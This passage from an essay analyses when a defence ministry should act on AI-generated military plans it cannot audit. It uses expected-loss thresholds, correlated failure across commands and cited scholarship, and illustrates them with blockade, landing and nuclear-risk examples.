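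Correlated failure is a more serious problem. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* warns that if commanders at every level rely on AI, the army may centralise its decisions in one imperfect model. Suppose ten corps commanders each have a 10% chance of making a disastrous error. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five of them make one is only 0.16%. If all ten follow the same AI, with the same 10% chance of error, all ten corps may fail together 10% of the time. The average number of disasters is one in both cases, but an army that can recover from losing one corps may not recover from losing all ten.

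Human generals who learned the same doctrine can also fail together, as the French did in 1940, but an AI could spread an error faster and further. Correlated failure raises L rather than lowering p, so the ministry can't deal with it by collecting more good test results. The ministry could give different commands different AI systems, but these may have learned from much of the same text.

### Whether to act without understanding

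Hill and Blair expect commanders to have to choose between acting on advice they don't understand and risking defeat by an enemy with AI. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and took longer to decide because they questioned the system's logic. Hill and Blair propose that several AI systems cross-check one another so that commanders can act faster.

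Their argument depends on advanced AI being far better than people at planning in some complex domains, and their examples are games such as chess, Go and StarCraft. If AI planners turn out to be worse at war than at games, an enemy that executes plans it can't audit will often execute bad ones, and leaders who hesitated will have been right. The danger of falling behind is a reason to find out quickly whether the plans are sound, but it isn't evidence that they are.

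Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes human judgement more important in war. Machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and both may be scarce in war. According to Georgia Tech, judgement here means working out how best to act in line with goals and values.

In the threshold formula, prediction helps estimate p, but deciding how bad each kind of failure would be takes judgement. The two are hard to separate in an opaque plan, because it already contains choices about whose lives to risk and nobody can see how the system made them. The ministry could reduce this problem by setting limits in advance, such as a maximum number of troops ashore. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft campaign plans, but better predictions wouldn't remove the need for such choices.

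Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that command requires abductive logic, reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most plausible explanation. Machine learning relies on inductive logic, which generalises from past cases, and they say that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

An old story, which Gallitelli calls apocryphal, illustrates their worry. American officials fed data about the Vietnam War into a computer, asked when they would win, and left for the weekend. On Monday they found a card saying they had won in 1965.

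If Hunter and Bowen are right, p is low for any system based on machine learning, and good test results should barely change it. But testers can check whether a system can explain a surprise by showing it an odd enemy deployment, asking what it means, and comparing its answer with what the enemy then does. AI systems also now match superforecasters on some questions about world politics, which is hard to explain if they can't reason from incomplete evidence. Forecasting differs from command, though, so this weakens the argument without refuting it.

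Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, takes almost the opposite view of abduction and thinks AI is particularly valuable for supporting it. In his example, a model detects that some armoured vehicles are spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, then use the model to look for radio signals and supply movements that fit either explanation.

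Pfaff, of the US Army War College, also thinks reliability is the wrong basis for trusting a plan. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. A very reliable system can also be dangerous because people stop watching it. He would instead ask how well people and machines together fit their environment. Commanders would repeatedly assess whether the whole system presents the situation clearly, produces plausible explanations and improves with feedback.

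This would help a staff notice during a campaign that its picture of the enemy was wrong. It is less useful for deciding whether to start one, since it gives no probability to compare with a threshold. People would also judge what counts as plausible, so they might reject sound but strange plans. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to a predator's trust in its senses, and says that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. But a state may not survive one failed campaign.

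### How the situation changes the threshold

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, which varies enormously from one campaign to another. The table gives illustrative cases.

| Situation | Loss if unsound, as a multiple of the gain if sound | Chance of soundness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 90% |
| Staff can usually stop a failing plan early | 3 | 75% |
| Understood plan will probably lose | 0.2 | 17% |
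| Unsound plan leads to nuclear war | 25,000 | 99.996% |

In the second case, the staff notices that an unsound plan is failing early enough to stop it three quarters of the time, and the loss is then only G. Otherwise the loss is 9 times G, so the average loss is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3 times G. Ships can return from a blockade more easily than troops can leave a beach under fire, so when the ministry can't audit a plan, it should demand less evidence for a blockade than for a landing.

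When officers can't audit a plan, it is harder for them to know when to stop, because they can't tell an expected setback from the plan's collapse. The ministry could require the strategist to name checkable milestones before the campaign, such as closing the port by day ten, and stop the campaign if the plan missed them.

The third case assumes that the opaque plan has a 70% chance of winning if sound and 10% if unsound, while the understood plan has a 20% chance. Choosing the opaque plan raises the ministry's chance of winning by 50 percentage points if the plan is sound and lowers it by ten if it is unsound, so the ministry should prefer it if it is more than 17% likely to be sound. If the understood plan had a 60% chance of winning, that threshold would be 83%. A state that is about to lose can therefore reasonably execute a plan that is probably unsound.

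Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, similarly argues that China's improved forces make military AI urgent for the United States, even though the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate it will be. She wants the Pentagon to develop those tools while senior commanders spend two to four years testing new ways of using AI in wargames.

The 17% figure holds only if failure is no worse than ordinary defeat. If the understood plan would lose a province and the opaque one might lose the whole country, the threshold rises again. Leaders who would lose office either way may ignore that difference, a behavior political scientists call gambling for resurrection. A ministry should therefore ask people whose careers don't depend on the war to estimate how likely defeat is and how bad it would be.

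Time pressure can affect how people judge a plan without making the plan any sounder, as a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine illustrates. An AI called ARGUS strongly recommends an attack that could start a wider war in Europe, and jamming stops an officer from checking with the unit on the ground. A colleague reminds her that ARGUS was almost always right in training.

Suppose the opaque plan in the original example has an 80% chance of being sound, which is low enough that the ministry should prefer the blockade. A two-day trial at sea would catch 90% of unsound plans and pass every sound one. If the ministry executes the plan only after a pass, its average gain over the blockade is (0.8 × 1 − 0.02 × 9)G = 0.62G. The trial is worth running unless the expected loss from the delay is greater than 0.62G. If there is no time for a trial, the ministry should choose the blockade, unless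 the blockade has become much less likely to work.

The nuclear case assumes that a sound plan saves 2,000 lives and an unsound one kills 50 million. To be justified, the opaque plan can add no more than about 1 in 25,000 to the risk of nuclear war that the blockade carries. Showing this from results alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 75,000 campaigns without a nuclear war. Kuntz leaves nuclear weapons out of her report, but she expects errors involving them to have even greater consequences.

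The ministry would have to limit the risk in some other way. It could forbid attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, early-warning radars and national leadership, and have officers check every order against that list, which they could do without understanding the plan. The enemy might still mistake a permitted attack for the start of a nuclear war.
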